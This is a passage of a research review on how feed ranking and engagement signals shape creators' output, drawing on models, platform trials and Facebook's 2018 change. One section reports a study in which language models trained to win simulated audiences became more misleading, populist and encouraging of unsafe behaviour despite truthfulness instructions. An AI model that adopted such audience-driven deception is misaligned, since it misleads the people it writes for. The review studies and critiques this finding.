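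In a version of the model based on watch time, with two groups of users, engagement ranking can give higher welfare than random choice if the groups' tolerances are fairly close, and lower welfare if they are far apart.

Welfare never falls below zero in the model, because users can judge an item before they consume it. Someone who has to watch a repair video to discover that it is padded doesn't have this protection. The model also leaves out users who choose their clicks to influence the feed.

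### How signal weights direct gaming

Immorlica and colleagues treat engagement as a single number, but feeds such as X's combine several signals with different weights. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, study how these weights affect creators. Two creators compete to be ranked first for one user. One has a better item, and neither can change the value of their item, but both can spend effort on getting more of each reaction. In equilibrium, each creator's effort on signal j is

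f × w_j / a_j

Here w_j is the signal's weight and a_j measures how hard the signal is to manipulate. The factor f measures how much a small increase in score changes the chance of ranking first. Doubling one signal's weight relative to another's therefore doubles the effort creators put into gaming it relative to the other.

Suppose a feed uses clicks and likes. The better item leads by 0.6 on likes and 0.3 on clicks, so likes are the better guide to value. But likes are rarer, so the feed predicts them less accurately, with an error variance of 0.36 compared with 0.09 for clicks. The best weights for the user are proportional to the lead divided by the variance, which is about 1.7 for likes and 3.3 for clicks, so clicks get two-thirds of the weight. If likes also take four times as much effort to manipulate, the model gives the following results.

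| Weight on clicks and likes | Better item ranks first | Effort on gaming clicks | Effort on gaming likes | Cost to each creator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3, 1/3 | 84% | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.086 |
| 1/3, 2/3 | 80% | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.025 |

Creators prefer the second set of weights because they waste less effort under it. Users prefer the first, and the gaming doesn't harm them because both creators put the same effort into it, which leaves the ranking unchanged. This assumes that gaming doesn't change an item's value. If gaming makes items worse, as in Immorlica and colleagues' model, users, like creators, have a reason to want less weight on signals that are easy to manipulate.

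Milli, Pierson and Garg tested their weights for users on about 70 million web links shared on Facebook. They treated the "love" reaction as the sign that a user valued a link, and ranked popular links from 2017 by six types of reaction. Their weights produced more value by this measure than Facebook's own, which counted each emoji reaction as five likes. The top links also contained less misinformation and came from better-quality sites, though the weights weren't chosen to improve either. However, the test reranked links that already existed, so it doesn't show what publishers would have made under the new weights.

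More recent evidence suggests that signals differ in how well they reflect what people value. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, collected the feeds of 715 US users of X in autumn 2024 and used a language model to label the values each post expressed, such as tradition or caring. The values in posts from accounts people followed tended to match their stated values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The correlation between people's stated values and the values that the ranking amplified was −0.15.

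The next table shows how well people's own reactions matched their stated values.

| Reaction | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Likes | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replies | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Replies were the worst guide, yet code that Twitter released in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues think that people often reply to a post to object to it, and that the feed then shows them more posts like it. They had only 961 reactions from 149 people, and they note that nobody has yet tested this explanation causally.

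### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018, Facebook changed its News Feed to promote what it called "meaningful social interactions". *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes the change from internal documents. To measure success, Facebook gave a like one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text five, and a significant comment 30. If creators respond as in Milli, Pierson and Garg's model, they should shift effort toward provoking comments.

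The documents contain several reports of this. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook in autumn 2018 that the feed rewarded divisive posts, and that BuzzFeed's staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". In April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that an unnamed Polish party's social media team estimated that it had gone from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative because of the change. Parties in Spain told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India.

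These documents are good evidence of what publishers and parties told Facebook, but weaker evidence of what they did or why. BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018, so it had an interest in criticising the new feed. A party may also find it convenient to blame an algorithm for its own attacks.

Outside data support only part of the account. Dominik Batorski, a founder of the analytics firm Sotrender, analysed Polish parties' posts (Washington Post, carried by Stars and Stripes, 2021). He found that negative posts became more likely to be widely shared after 2018, which fits the claim that the incentive changed. But the opposition party Civic Platform seems to have turned more negative in 2015, when it lost an election, and the governing Law and Justice party's main page became more positive after 2018. Batorski looked only at official pages, and much of the fighting took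 place elsewhere, so the unnamed party's estimate could still be right.

Evidence from other countries has similar gaps. In Spain, insults and threats on public political pages rose 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, but the clashes could explain the rise. In the United States, Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a study in which total shares of local Republican parties' posts doubled relative to those of local Democratic parties. The researchers couldn't establish the cause, and shares measure how far posts spread, not what the parties chose to write.

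Facebook spokesman Andy Stone rejected the broader charge. "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," he told Hagey and Horwitz, adding that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. In a fuller statement to Fox Business, reported in *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, the company said the change was meant to encourage conversations between family and friends, which research showed were better for people's well-being. The internal documents also show that users found posts from people close to them more meaningful, and that the change slowed a decline in comments.

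Responding to the claim that publishers and parties changed their posts, Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president of engineering, largely accepted that people will exploit any optimisation, and said the company had a team to limit the damage. In spring 2020, Facebook reduced the weight that civic and health posts got from predicted comments and reshares further down a chain of sharing. Early tests had shown that this reduced the spread of false content. According to an internal memo, Mark Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend the change more widely if it materially reduced the interactions that Facebook was trying to increase. By October 2020, the company had also cut the weight of the angry emoji from five to zero. A year later, the far-right Confederation party in Poland, whose emotional posts did well on Facebook, told the Post that it hadn't noticed much effect.

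### Language models trained to win an audience

In the Facebook case, nobody could observe what the same publishers would have posted under the old feed, but a simulation allows that comparison. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. The models worked from real product descriptions, candidate biographies and news articles, with instructions to stay truthful.

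For each source text, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 different audience members, who each commented on the messages and picked the one they preferred. El and Zou trained the writing model to imitate the winning messages and, in the version shown below, to predict the audience's comments. They then used GPT-4o to check new messages for false or misleading claims. A win rate of 50% means that training made a model no more persuasive than before.

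| Task | Model | Win rate against untrained version | Misleading before training | Misleading after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric in election statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in social media posts, and both increased in both models. Bad behaviour rose in nine of ten combinations of model and behaviour. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more accurate. Misleading social media posts from Qwen had the largest relative increase, 189%, but from a low base, so the rise amounts to about three more in every hundred posts. One misleading post reported 80 deaths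 in a bombing when the news article had said at least 78.

The experiment shows that training a model on an audience's choices can make it less truthful, even when it is instructed not to deceive. It is less clear that the competition itself is responsible. Qwen became hardly any better at selling, yet its rate of misleading pitches rose by 40%. Training a model on any set of its own messages might make it more careless with facts. A comparison with a model trained on randomly chosen messages would separate the two explanations, but the main results don't include one.

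The simulated audience also couldn't check claims or remember who had misled it before. El and Zou did test one result on people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. This confirms that the pitches became more persuasive to humans, but it doesn't show that the misleading ones were the reason. The experiment had no feed and no human creators, so its percentages can't be used to predict how much deception a real platform would produce.

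### Why platforms still rely on engagement

A platform wants users to enjoy the service and keep coming back, but this goal is too general to determine which post to show a particular person next. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* explains that platforms need a more specific goal to choose posts. They can collect engagement data from nearly every session at no extra cost, while few people answer surveys.

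Scarcity matters because a rare signal is hard to predict for each user and item. In the example with clicks and likes, the user was better off when the feed gave more weight to clicks, even though likes were the better guide to value. According to Milli, Pierson and Garg, Netflix came to rely more on what people watched than on their ratings for a similar reason. Even likes are uncommon. Epstein and colleagues recorded 31,536 views of posts but fewer than a thousand likes, reposts and replies.

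Engagement also contains information about what users value. Users in the Twitter audit slightly preferred the engagement-based feed overall, and people's likes and reposts on X mostly fitted their stated values. Dropping these signals would leave the feed with much less to learn from. The simulated feed based on stated preferences also had the drawback of showing users fewer posts from the other political side.

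Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report on a workshop of 18 specialists, including staff from seven major platforms. They believe that non-engagement signals could benefit both platforms and society much more than they do now, but that platforms struggle to use them at scale because the data are limited in quantity and quality.

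A platform can partly get around this scarcity by using surveys to set the weights on engagement signals instead of ranking posts by survey answers. A few thousand answers may be enough to show that replies reflect value less well than reposts do, even if they are far too few to predict what each user thinks of each post. Facebook has run surveys of this kind. A platform would have to repeat its surveys, however, because creators will respond to the new weights, and a signal may reflect value less well once they have learned to produce it with little effort.

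## What field experiments show about creators' responses

The models assume that creators notice what the feed rewards and change their work accordingly. A platform can test part of this by giving randomly chosen creators extra exposure and comparing what they publish with what others publish. In most such trials, creators who got more attention published more. There is much less evidence on whether they made better items, changed topic or planned ahead.

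### Extra exposure for small creators

Hu, Huang and Zhang, in *Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development*, report two experiments that a large Asian short-video platform ran in 2022 on creators with fewer than 1,000 followers, who make up about 99% of its creators. In the first, which ran for two weeks in March, the platform picked about 480,000 of these creators at random and gave their videos more weight in its ranking. They received 265.65% more exposure and uploaded 5.87% more videos than a control group of the same size.

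Creators in this trial responded in the direction the models predict, but only slightly. In the model of output by Yao, Liao and colleagues, a small creator whose total cost rises with the square of the number of items would publish in proportion to the exposure each item brings. Exposure per video rose by a factor of about 3.5, so such a creator would eventually publish about 3.5 times as many videos, whereas the real creators published 1.06 times as many.

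Part of the gap may exist because the trial lasted only two weeks, which gave creators little time to adapt. Most of these small creators may also have gained little exposure despite the average increase, because the most-viewed 0.83% of them received 79% of the group's views. Many people with a handful of followers may post mainly for friends and care little about a larger audience.

Hu, Huang and Zhang report that the most-viewed small creators responded more strongly than the others, and suggest directing extra exposure to them. These creators each added about seven times as many videos as the others, but they already posted about 13 times as much. The published estimates therefore imply that their output rose by about 3%, compared with about 6% for the rest.

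More videos help users only if the videos are worth watching. In the second experiment, run in December 2022 with 13.6 million viewers, the platform removed a random half of small creators' videos from the pool it could recommend to a third of the viewers. Those viewers spent 0.33% more time watching. Small creators' videos seem to hold attention less well. Viewers watched at least 90% of the video in 16% of views, compared with 36% for other creators' videos.

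With the removal, viewing time rose among less active viewers and fell among the most active 1.8%, who account for 42% of all viewing time. Hu, Huang and Zhang think that active viewers value the variety small creators provide, and they propose showing more of these creators' videos to active viewers and fewer to everyone else. They haven't tested this policy, and the evidence for it is weak. The difference between the two groups is statistically significant, but the fall among active viewers was only about 0.1% and, judging by the published standard errors, could easily be due to chance.

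### Likes and comments as a reward

Creators may respond more to the reactions they get than to exposure itself. Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak (2026), in *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?*, analyse a trial with 4.9 million Twitter users. For two weeks in September 2021, Twitter multiplied the ranking scores of a third of these users' tweets by 16. Users couldn't see how often Twitter showed their tweets, but they could see the likes, retweets and replies. The table gives the number of these reactions per user during the boost.

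| Reactions received | Control group | Boosted group |
|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 1 | 1 |
| Median | 8 | 8 |
| 75th percentile | 40 | 46 |
| Mean | 269 | 724 |

The mean nearly tripled, but the median didn't change, so most of the extra reactions went to a minority of users. In the two weeks after the boost ended, boosted users spent 1% more time on Twitter than the control group and posted 1.7% more tweets.

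Mummalaneni and colleagues also estimate how users with different histories respond to one extra reaction. On average, an extra reaction led a user to spend 8.4 more seconds on Twitter over the following two weeks. Among the most responsive 1% of users, the average increase was about 2.4 minutes. These users tended to have older accounts and more followers. They also tended to use Twitter less regularly, although the median user in this group was still active on 13 days out of 14.

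These estimates can't be scaled up to predict the effect of a large boost. One extra reaction led to an estimated 0.042 more tweets. At that rate, the 456 extra reactions that the average boosted user received would have led to about 19 more tweets, but the actual difference was 0.66. One likely reason is that many of the extra reactions went to users who already received so many that another one made little difference.

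*Paying Attention* (Srinivasan, 2023) finds diminishing returns of this kind in data on two billion Reddit posts. It counts a post as viral if it has at least 21 more upvotes than downvotes, which puts it in the top fifth of posts. In the month after their first viral post, users posted 183% more than before, going from about one post a month to about three. The increase was largest at the start and then faded. The increase was about as large after a post with 21 to 26 net upvotes as after one with more than 531. Data on about 9,000 TikTok creators show a similar pattern, with a 190% increase in posting.

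Viral posts were not randomly assigned, so Srinivasan compares these users with others around the time of an ordinary post. The sudden jump in output is evidence against a gradual improvement in skill as the cause. A burst of enthusiasm could still explain some of the jump, since people who put more effort into Reddit for a few weeks would post more and be more likely to have a post go viral. Output had already risen slightly in the two days before the viral post, so the 183% figure may overstate the effect of attention.

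Srinivasan also ran a randomised trial on Reddit with about 90,000 users. A language model wrote short, friendly comments, and over 1,000 bot accounts posted them under about 2% of these users' posts. Users who received three extra comments published about 15% more posts over the next week, but six extra comments had no measurable effect.

The six-comment version seems to have aroused suspicion. Its comments drew more downvotes, and replies to them were 61% more likely to mention bots. Among users whose posts were treated, those who received comments with fewer downvotes posted more than the others. But Srinivasan made this comparison after seeing the main result, and the downvotes weren't randomly assigned. The trial supports the view that a little attention increases output, but it is weak evidence of diminishing returns.

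If the first few reactions matter most, a platform can increase output by spreading attention more widely. In Srinivasan's model, creators can't control whether an item turns out well. If returns to attention diminish fast enough, the platform does best to show users some poor items, because guaranteed attention persuades more people to publish and some of what they publish is good.

### Creators are also viewers

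In the models covered so far, the feed influences creators only through the reward for their own work, but most creators on social media also watch what others make. In *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues report a January 2021 trial that changed only what creators saw. A video platform hid a random 15% of its most popular creators from a tenth of its users for eight days. The researchers analysed 100,000 users from the treated and control groups who had both watched and uploaded videos in the previous month.

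The typical creator watched by treated users had about a quarter fewer followers than the typical creator watched by the control group. Treated users watched 1.34% less and uploaded 2.71% more videos. The platform hadn't changed how it ranked their own videos, so a model in which creators respond only to exposure would predict no change in uploads.

Zeng and colleagues suggest two explanations. People who watch less have more time to make videos, and people who see less popular creators may feel that they too could succeed. The trial can't separate the two, but the extra time alone could explain the result. Someone who usually watches for an hour a day saves 48 seconds a day, which adds up to about three and a half hours over 37 weeks. For someone who uploads once a week, a 2.71% increase is one extra video in that period.

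This makes any change that moves exposure from stars to small creators harder to interpret. Small creators may publish more because they get a larger audience, or because the feed now shows them fewer stars.

### Quality, topic and forward planning

The evidence on quality comes almost entirely from users' reactions. In the trial with small creators, the boost had no significant effect on likes or comments per view, and shares per view rose by 3.4%, which was borderline significant. The platform counted only views that lasted longer than a set minimum, so a video that most people skipped at once could still score well on these measures. The comparison also covers only the 19% of creators who uploaded during the trial, and the boost may have changed who uploaded.

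Zeng and colleagues tracked likes, comments and shares per video for two years after upload and found no significant change, though they note the same problem with who chose to upload. After Reddit users went viral, their posts were about as popular as before, while on TikTok, likes per view rose by 20%. Because TikTok's feed determines who sees each video, this rise could reflect a more receptive audience.

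Overall, there is no sign that creators who published more lowered their standards, but little evidence that attention led them to make better items. Reactions are also a poor measure of user welfare, as the padded tap-repair video shows. Hu, Huang and Zhang looked for more direct signs of effort and found that boosted creators did not make longer videos than before. These creators posted 37% more replies to comments per video, but they probably had more comments to answer because their audience was larger.

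Neither these studies nor the Instagram experiment with neglected user groups reports whether creators changed topics. So they can't test the predictions that creators crowd onto popular topics when the feed explores heavily and specialise when ranking is strict.

It is even harder to test whether creators plan ahead. The platforms gave some creators extra exposure regardless of what they made, and without their knowledge. In the models, effort depends on how much more exposure a creator gets for a better item, and the trials weren't designed to change that.

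Creators may respond to past attention without planning for future exposure. Reddit's main rankings depend on each post's votes, not the author's earlier success, so a hit does little to raise the exposure of the next post. People still post more after a hit, and they may do so because they find attention encouraging.

A direct test of the theorem by Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues would need groups of creators who face feeds with different learning rates and know about the difference. The platform would also have to measure the quality of their work for months in a way that doesn't depend on engagement.

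### Why a trial can't show the effect of changing the whole feed

Exposure is relative, so a boost works only if other creators don't get it too. Mummalaneni and colleagues point out that if Twitter had multiplied every tweet's score by 16, the order of the tweets would have stayed the same. Researchers therefore can't predict the effect of boosting many creators from the effect of boosting a few.

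Suppose a feed divides all views among 100 equally good creators in proportion to a weight it assigns each of them. Each creator starts with 1% of views and posts ten videos a week. They post one more video a week each time their views double and one fewer each time their views halve. The platform then multiplies some creators' weights by four.

| Creators boosted | Share of views, boosted creator | Share of views, other creator | Weekly videos, boosted creator | Weekly videos, other creator | Total weekly videos |
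|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.00% | – | 10.0 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 3.88% | 0.97% | 12.0 | 10.0 | 998 |
| 50 | 1.60% | 0.40% | 10.7 | 8.7 | 968 |
| All 100 | 1.00% | – | 10.0 | – | 1,000 |

A trial would find that boosted creators post two more videos a week than the others, whether the platform boosts one creator or 50. Yet total output falls in both cases. When half the creators get the boost, most of the measured difference comes from the control group posting less, because both groups compete for the same viewers. Statisticians call it interference when one participant's treatment affects another's results.

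Real trials limit interference by keeping the boosted group small. Twitter boosted about 0.8% of its active users, and the trial with small creators involved less than 1% of the platform's traffic. The control groups therefore lost very little exposure, and the comparisons give a reasonable estimate of what a boost does for a few creators. But the extra views would otherwise have gone to other creators, most of them outside the trial, and neither study measures how much less those creators published.

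Total output could rise if the creators who gain exposure respond more strongly than those who lose it. This is plausible when exposure moves from stars to unknown creators, because attention has diminishing returns. To measure the change in total output, a platform has to observe both groups, for example by giving each version of the feed its own creators and users, as Instagram did.

Another limit is that the randomised boosts lasted about two weeks, while the models describe where creators end up after they have fully adapted. A creator can post an extra video tomorrow but may need months to learn a new subject or buy better equipment, so a short trial can miss changes in topic and quality. It can also overstate the lasting effect on output if creators lose their initial enthusiasm, as they seem to do after a viral post.

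### When the feed learns from the trial

A trial can also change the feed itself, because the feed learns from users' reactions to what the trial shows them. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a spring 2022 campaign by a Chinese short-video platform to reduce late-night use. The platform recruited 28 celebrities to record short videos urging viewers to go to sleep. For a random tenth of users, it raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. until it had shown the user one.

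During the campaign week, 18.5% of treated users received at least one reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. Treated users' late-night use was 14.75% higher than the control group's, and their total use was 2.18% higher. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after the campaign, even though the boost had ended.

Luo and colleagues explain this as forced exploration. They argue that the feed had been showing some users too few celebrity videos to learn that those users liked them. The campaign supplied the missing data, and the feed then recommended more videos of related kinds. Over the next eight weeks, the share of games, anime and sport in treated users' recommendations rose, while the share of cars and books fell. In general, topics gained more if they had often appeared alongside celebrity videos in users' feeds before the campaign. The campaign didn't affect how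 live streams were ranked, and time spent on them stayed the same, so treated users hadn't simply come to like the whole app more.

The trial is strong evidence that a brief, small change to a feed can have lasting effects on use and on what the feed recommends, but the reason for these effects is less certain. The share of celebrity videos rose by only 0.6% after the campaign, compared with 3.9% for games, which is odd if the feed had learned that users liked celebrity videos. Treated users were also on the app more at night, and the feed takes the time of day into account, which may partly explain the shift in topics. Luo and colleagues report the largest increase in recommended celebrity videos among users who had previously seen a moderate number of them, as their explanation predicts, but the differences between groups aren't statistically significant. A clearer test would include users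 who saw the reminders but whose reactions the feed didn't learn from.

The same process could affect trials that boost creators. Extra exposure gives the feed more data on the boosted creators' videos, so their exposure may stay higher or drop once the boost ends, depending on how users reacted. Luo and colleagues note that because the feed pools data across users, the control group's recommendations may have shifted in the same direction, which would make their estimates too low. In a trial with creators, if viewers like a boosted creator's travel videos, the feed may also start showing more travel videos by creators in the control group. That would narrow the measured difference between the groups, while competition for viewers would widen it, so the trial could underestimate or overestimate the effect.

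## How the results change when the models' assumptions are relaxed

Most of the models assume that creators understand a feed well enough to plan around it, but field experiments can't yet show whether they do. Many also assume that creators eventually stop adjusting their work, that nobody joins or leaves, that good items take effort or money to make, and that users only react to what they see.

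### What creators know and when they plan

In Hu and colleagues' model, creators know the learning rate and can work out what they will gain from better quality. Real creators have to guess the rate, so slow learning reduces their effort only if they notice how slow it is. Those who guess wrong still weigh the cost of effort against future exposure, but they use the wrong rate. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a cost power of 2, effort in round 10,000 is at most 0.09 when creators know the rate. A creator who thinks the feed learns ten times faster than it does might put in up to 0.9, and one who thinks quality has no effect on the feed will put in nothing.

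Creators' ignorance of the required quality does more harm under the removal rules. If PunishHedge requires a quality of 0.30, a creator who believes that 0.25 is enough will publish one item and lose all later exposure. The platform could announce its standard, but creators would also need to judge their own work on the platform's scale.

Researchers who study how people use technology call informal beliefs about an algorithm "folk theories". *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reviews this research, much of it based on interviews with users. People form a rough idea of what the feed tracks and change their likes and comments accordingly. Many marginalised users and creators report that feeds suppress their content. Such reports are evidence of what people believe, and even wrong beliefs can change what creators publish. But the reports don't show that creators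 can estimate a learning rate or a temperature, as the models require.

The models also assume that creators can place an item exactly where they want in the embedding space. A summary of Hron and colleagues' work, published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, points out that the results hold however the feed obtains its embeddings. The results do depend on creators' control over those embeddings. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* notes that researchers are still working out how edits to a text change its embedding, so its simulations move points in the embedding space instead of editing documents.

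Imprecise control matters most for results that rely on tiny changes. In the exposure game with sport and travel, a tilt of 3° was enough to upset an equilibrium, but a creator who aims for 3° and lands anywhere within 10° can't reliably exploit that. Predictions about broad choices, such as whether anyone covers travel at all, depend much less on precise control.

Hu and colleagues also assume that creators fix their plans before the first round. If creators could react to one another, they might sustain effort by threatening to work harder whenever a rival publishes a poor item. A rough calculation suggests that under LinHedge these threats would raise the limit on effort without stopping its decline, because when the feed learns slowly, the punishment also takes effect slowly.

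With a discount factor of 0.9 and a cost power of 2, no creator will put an effort of more than 3 into an item. Suppose one creator stops working and every rival responds with the maximum effort. After k rounds, the creator's total has fallen behind a rival's by at most 6k more than it otherwise would have. This lowers the creator's chance of being shown by at most 1.5 × η × k, where η is the learning rate. The discounted loss over all later rounds is at most 135 × η. At a learning rate of 0.001, the creator would accept a cost of at most 0.135 to avoid this loss, which corresponds to an effort of at most 0.37. This limit is far above the 0.009 the theorem allows with fixed plans, but it also falls to zero as the learning rate does.

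### Whether creators settle down

An equilibrium is a useful prediction only if creators can reach it. Researchers often test this with "better-response dynamics", in which one creator at a time makes any change that raises their payoff, given what the others currently publish. The process stops only at a pure equilibrium. *The Search for Stability* (2023) describes these dynamics as a minimal assumption, since creators don't have to find their best option or move in any particular order.

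In *Content Provider Dynamics and Coordination in Recommendation Ecosystems* (2020), Ben-Porat, Rosenberg and Tennenholtz model bloggers who each pick one topic. The feed shows readers the best blog on the topic they want. A blogger's income is the number of readers multiplied by what each reader is worth to that blogger. They prove that the bloggers' choices always reach an equilibrium if, on every topic, a better blog earns at least as much per reader as a worse one. Their earlier paper, *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* (2018), proved this for two special cases and showed that convergence can fail under other ranking methods.

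If higher quality doesn't bring higher income, the bloggers may keep switching forever, even when the feed shows the best blog. This could happen if careful articles about personal finance please readers more but shallow ones earn more from affiliate links.

Convergence can also take a very long time. With P bloggers and T topics, Ben-Porat and colleagues construct cases that last at least ((T − 2)/P + 1)^P steps, which is about 26 billion for 10 bloggers and 102 topics. In these cases, each blogger is better than the previous one on every topic except a poor fallback topic. The weakest blogger moves through the topics, earning a little more each time, until a stronger one takes over the topic they have reached. The weakest then returns to the fallback topic and starts again. A third blogger displaces the second in the same way, so every move by a strong blogger restarts a long series of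 moves by weaker ones. With only three bloggers and five topics, the process can take more than 48 steps. These are worst cases with a carefully chosen order of moves, so they don't show that real creators would take nearly as long.

Even if creators settle quickly, they may settle on a poor outcome. In another of the paper's examples, 60% of readers want topic 1 and 40% want topic 2. On topic 1, the first blogger's work is worth 1 to a reader and the second's is worth 2/3. On topic 2, both bloggers' work is worth 1/3. But either blogger earns 1 per reader on topic 2, while on topic 1 the first earns 1/3 per reader and the second earns 1/5.

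| Topics chosen | First blogger earns | Second blogger earns | Readers' average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on topic 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| First on topic 1, second on topic 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

Both rows are equilibria. The first blogger earns the same in both, so a tiny payment for covering topic 1 would move the pair to the better outcome. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that the gap between the best and worst equilibrium can be arbitrarily large.

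They therefore propose that platforms suggest topics to creators, as YouTube already does in a basic way by teaching them how to find a niche. Their algorithm computes an equilibrium quickly, but not necessarily the best one, and how to find the best one is still an open problem. The NeurIPS meta-review of the paper (2020) recommended acceptance but expressed a "strong worry" about the use of best-response dynamics and pure equilibria, and asked for more argument about their practical relevance.

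An equilibrium may exist without creators ever finding it. *Competitive Retrieval* (2024) gives an example with two publishers and three search queries. After three best replies, the publishers have swapped their starting strategies, so the process can repeat indefinitely.

*Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* studies publishers who compete for citations in AI-generated answers. Each publisher starts with a document and incurs a penalty for moving away from it. The platform combines the documents closest to the question with its own knowledge to produce an answer, then cites publishers according to how close their documents are to that answer. When publishers change their documents, they can therefore also change the answer those documents are compared with.

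In the paper's simplest example, the answer is the average of three documents, each represented by one number, and the publisher closest to the answer gets all the credit. A publisher who moves to the midpoint between the other two always matches the new average. The table shows one case.

| Move | Publisher 1 | Publisher 2 | Publisher 3 | Answer | Publisher cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.700 | 0.600 | 2 |
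| 1 | 0.650 | 0.600 | 0.700 | 0.650 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.650 | 0.675 | 0.700 | 0.675 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.675 | 0.663 | 0.663 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.669 | 0.675 | 0.663 | 0.669 | 1 |

Each publisher in turn gains more than 0.75 by moving, so the process never ends. But the documents soon hardly change, because each move is about half as large as the last and all three documents approach 0.667. Users would see a nearly constant answer with a different citation each time. Failure to converge therefore doesn't always mean that content is unstable. In another example from the paper, where the answer is based on only two of the three documents, publishers swing back and forth across the whole range.

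The paper proves that publishers always settle if the platform uses every document and the citation share falls linearly with distance from the answer. If the platform uses only some of the documents, as most AI search systems do, this is no longer guaranteed. Nor is it guaranteed with softmax citation shares, but publishers settled in every simulation that used all the documents. When the closest publisher received the entire citation share, publishers rarely settled within 1,000 rounds.

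Yet users often did better under this unstable rule. It usually gave more relevant answers and citations than the stable rules, because publishers kept revising their documents to stay close to the answer. This constant revision was a burden on publishers. But when the platform added no knowledge of its own to the publishers' documents, the stable rules gave more relevant answers.

The lack of a stable outcome isn't in itself a reason to reject a ranking rule. Some guarantees hold even without one, such as Yao, Li and colleagues' limit on how much competition can harm users.

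Ben-Porat and colleagues expect incomplete information to make the problems worse, while *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* leaves open whether less-informed publishers would be more stable. In the three-publisher example, publishers who ignored small gains would still keep moving, since every gain is large, but publishers who couldn't control their embeddings precisely would soon find it hard to hit the midpoint.

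### Creators who leave and newcomers who arrive

A feed that shows everyone their best match can lose creators that some users depend on. *Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems* (Mladenov, Creager and colleagues, 2020) models creators who leave if their audience falls below a minimum. In one example, a feed has six users and three creators, A, B and C, who each need two users per period to stay. Users 1 to 3 like A's work best, users 4 and 5 prefer B's, and user 6 prefers C's. The table sets one of the example's free values to 0.1.

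| User | Best match, first period | Best match, later periods | Keeping all three creators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Total | 10.2 | 8.2 | 9.8 |

If the feed always shows the best match, C has only one user and leaves after the first period. User 6 then gets B, whose work is worth nothing to them. The feed can keep C by sending it user 5, but that leaves B with too few users to stay, so the feed also sends user 3 to B. Users 3 and 5 each lose 0.2 per period, and user 6 keeps the full value of 2. Compared with always showing the best match, this plan lowers the users' total value by 0.4 in the first period and raises it by 1.6 in every later one.

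Keeping a creator on the platform can require a larger sacrifice from some users. In a second example, a creator has nine users and needs ten to stay. Each of the nine gains 0.1 from this creator's work, but the tenth user has to give up 0.8, so total value rises by only 0.1. A platform that cared about its worst-treated user might let the creator leave.

The platform's best plan depends on which creators it keeps and who sees them. Mladenov and colleagues prove that finding this plan is computationally hard in general, but that an efficient method can guarantee at least 1/e of the best total, or about 37%. To use the method, the platform must know each creator's minimum audience, and creators may have a reason to overstate it.

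Creators in this model don't choose their quality, so supporting them doesn't reduce their effort. Support would reduce effort in Hu and colleagues' model, because a guaranteed audience lowers the reward for good work, just as forced exploration does. A platform that wanted both variety and effort could support only creators who meet a quality standard. Under the removal rules, however, the standard would have to leave creators enough profit to stay.

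De Pasquale and colleagues describe how early engagement brings more exposure, which brings more engagement, so established creators pull further ahead of newcomers. They argue that a platform should balance exposure over a long period instead of at every recommendation. Strict balance at each step can greatly reduce engagement, whereas balance over time may keep enough creators on the platform to improve its long-run results.

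Keeping every creator isn't always best, though, and pay schemes can deter newcomers. Zhu and colleagues find that when pay is proportional to quality, whether a newcomer enters depends on the cost of making low-quality items. In the paper's example, two creators each make an item of quality 0.5 and share a total reward of 1. A newcomer's first small amount of quality then earns about 1 per unit, so a newcomer whose first units of quality cost 4 each stays out.

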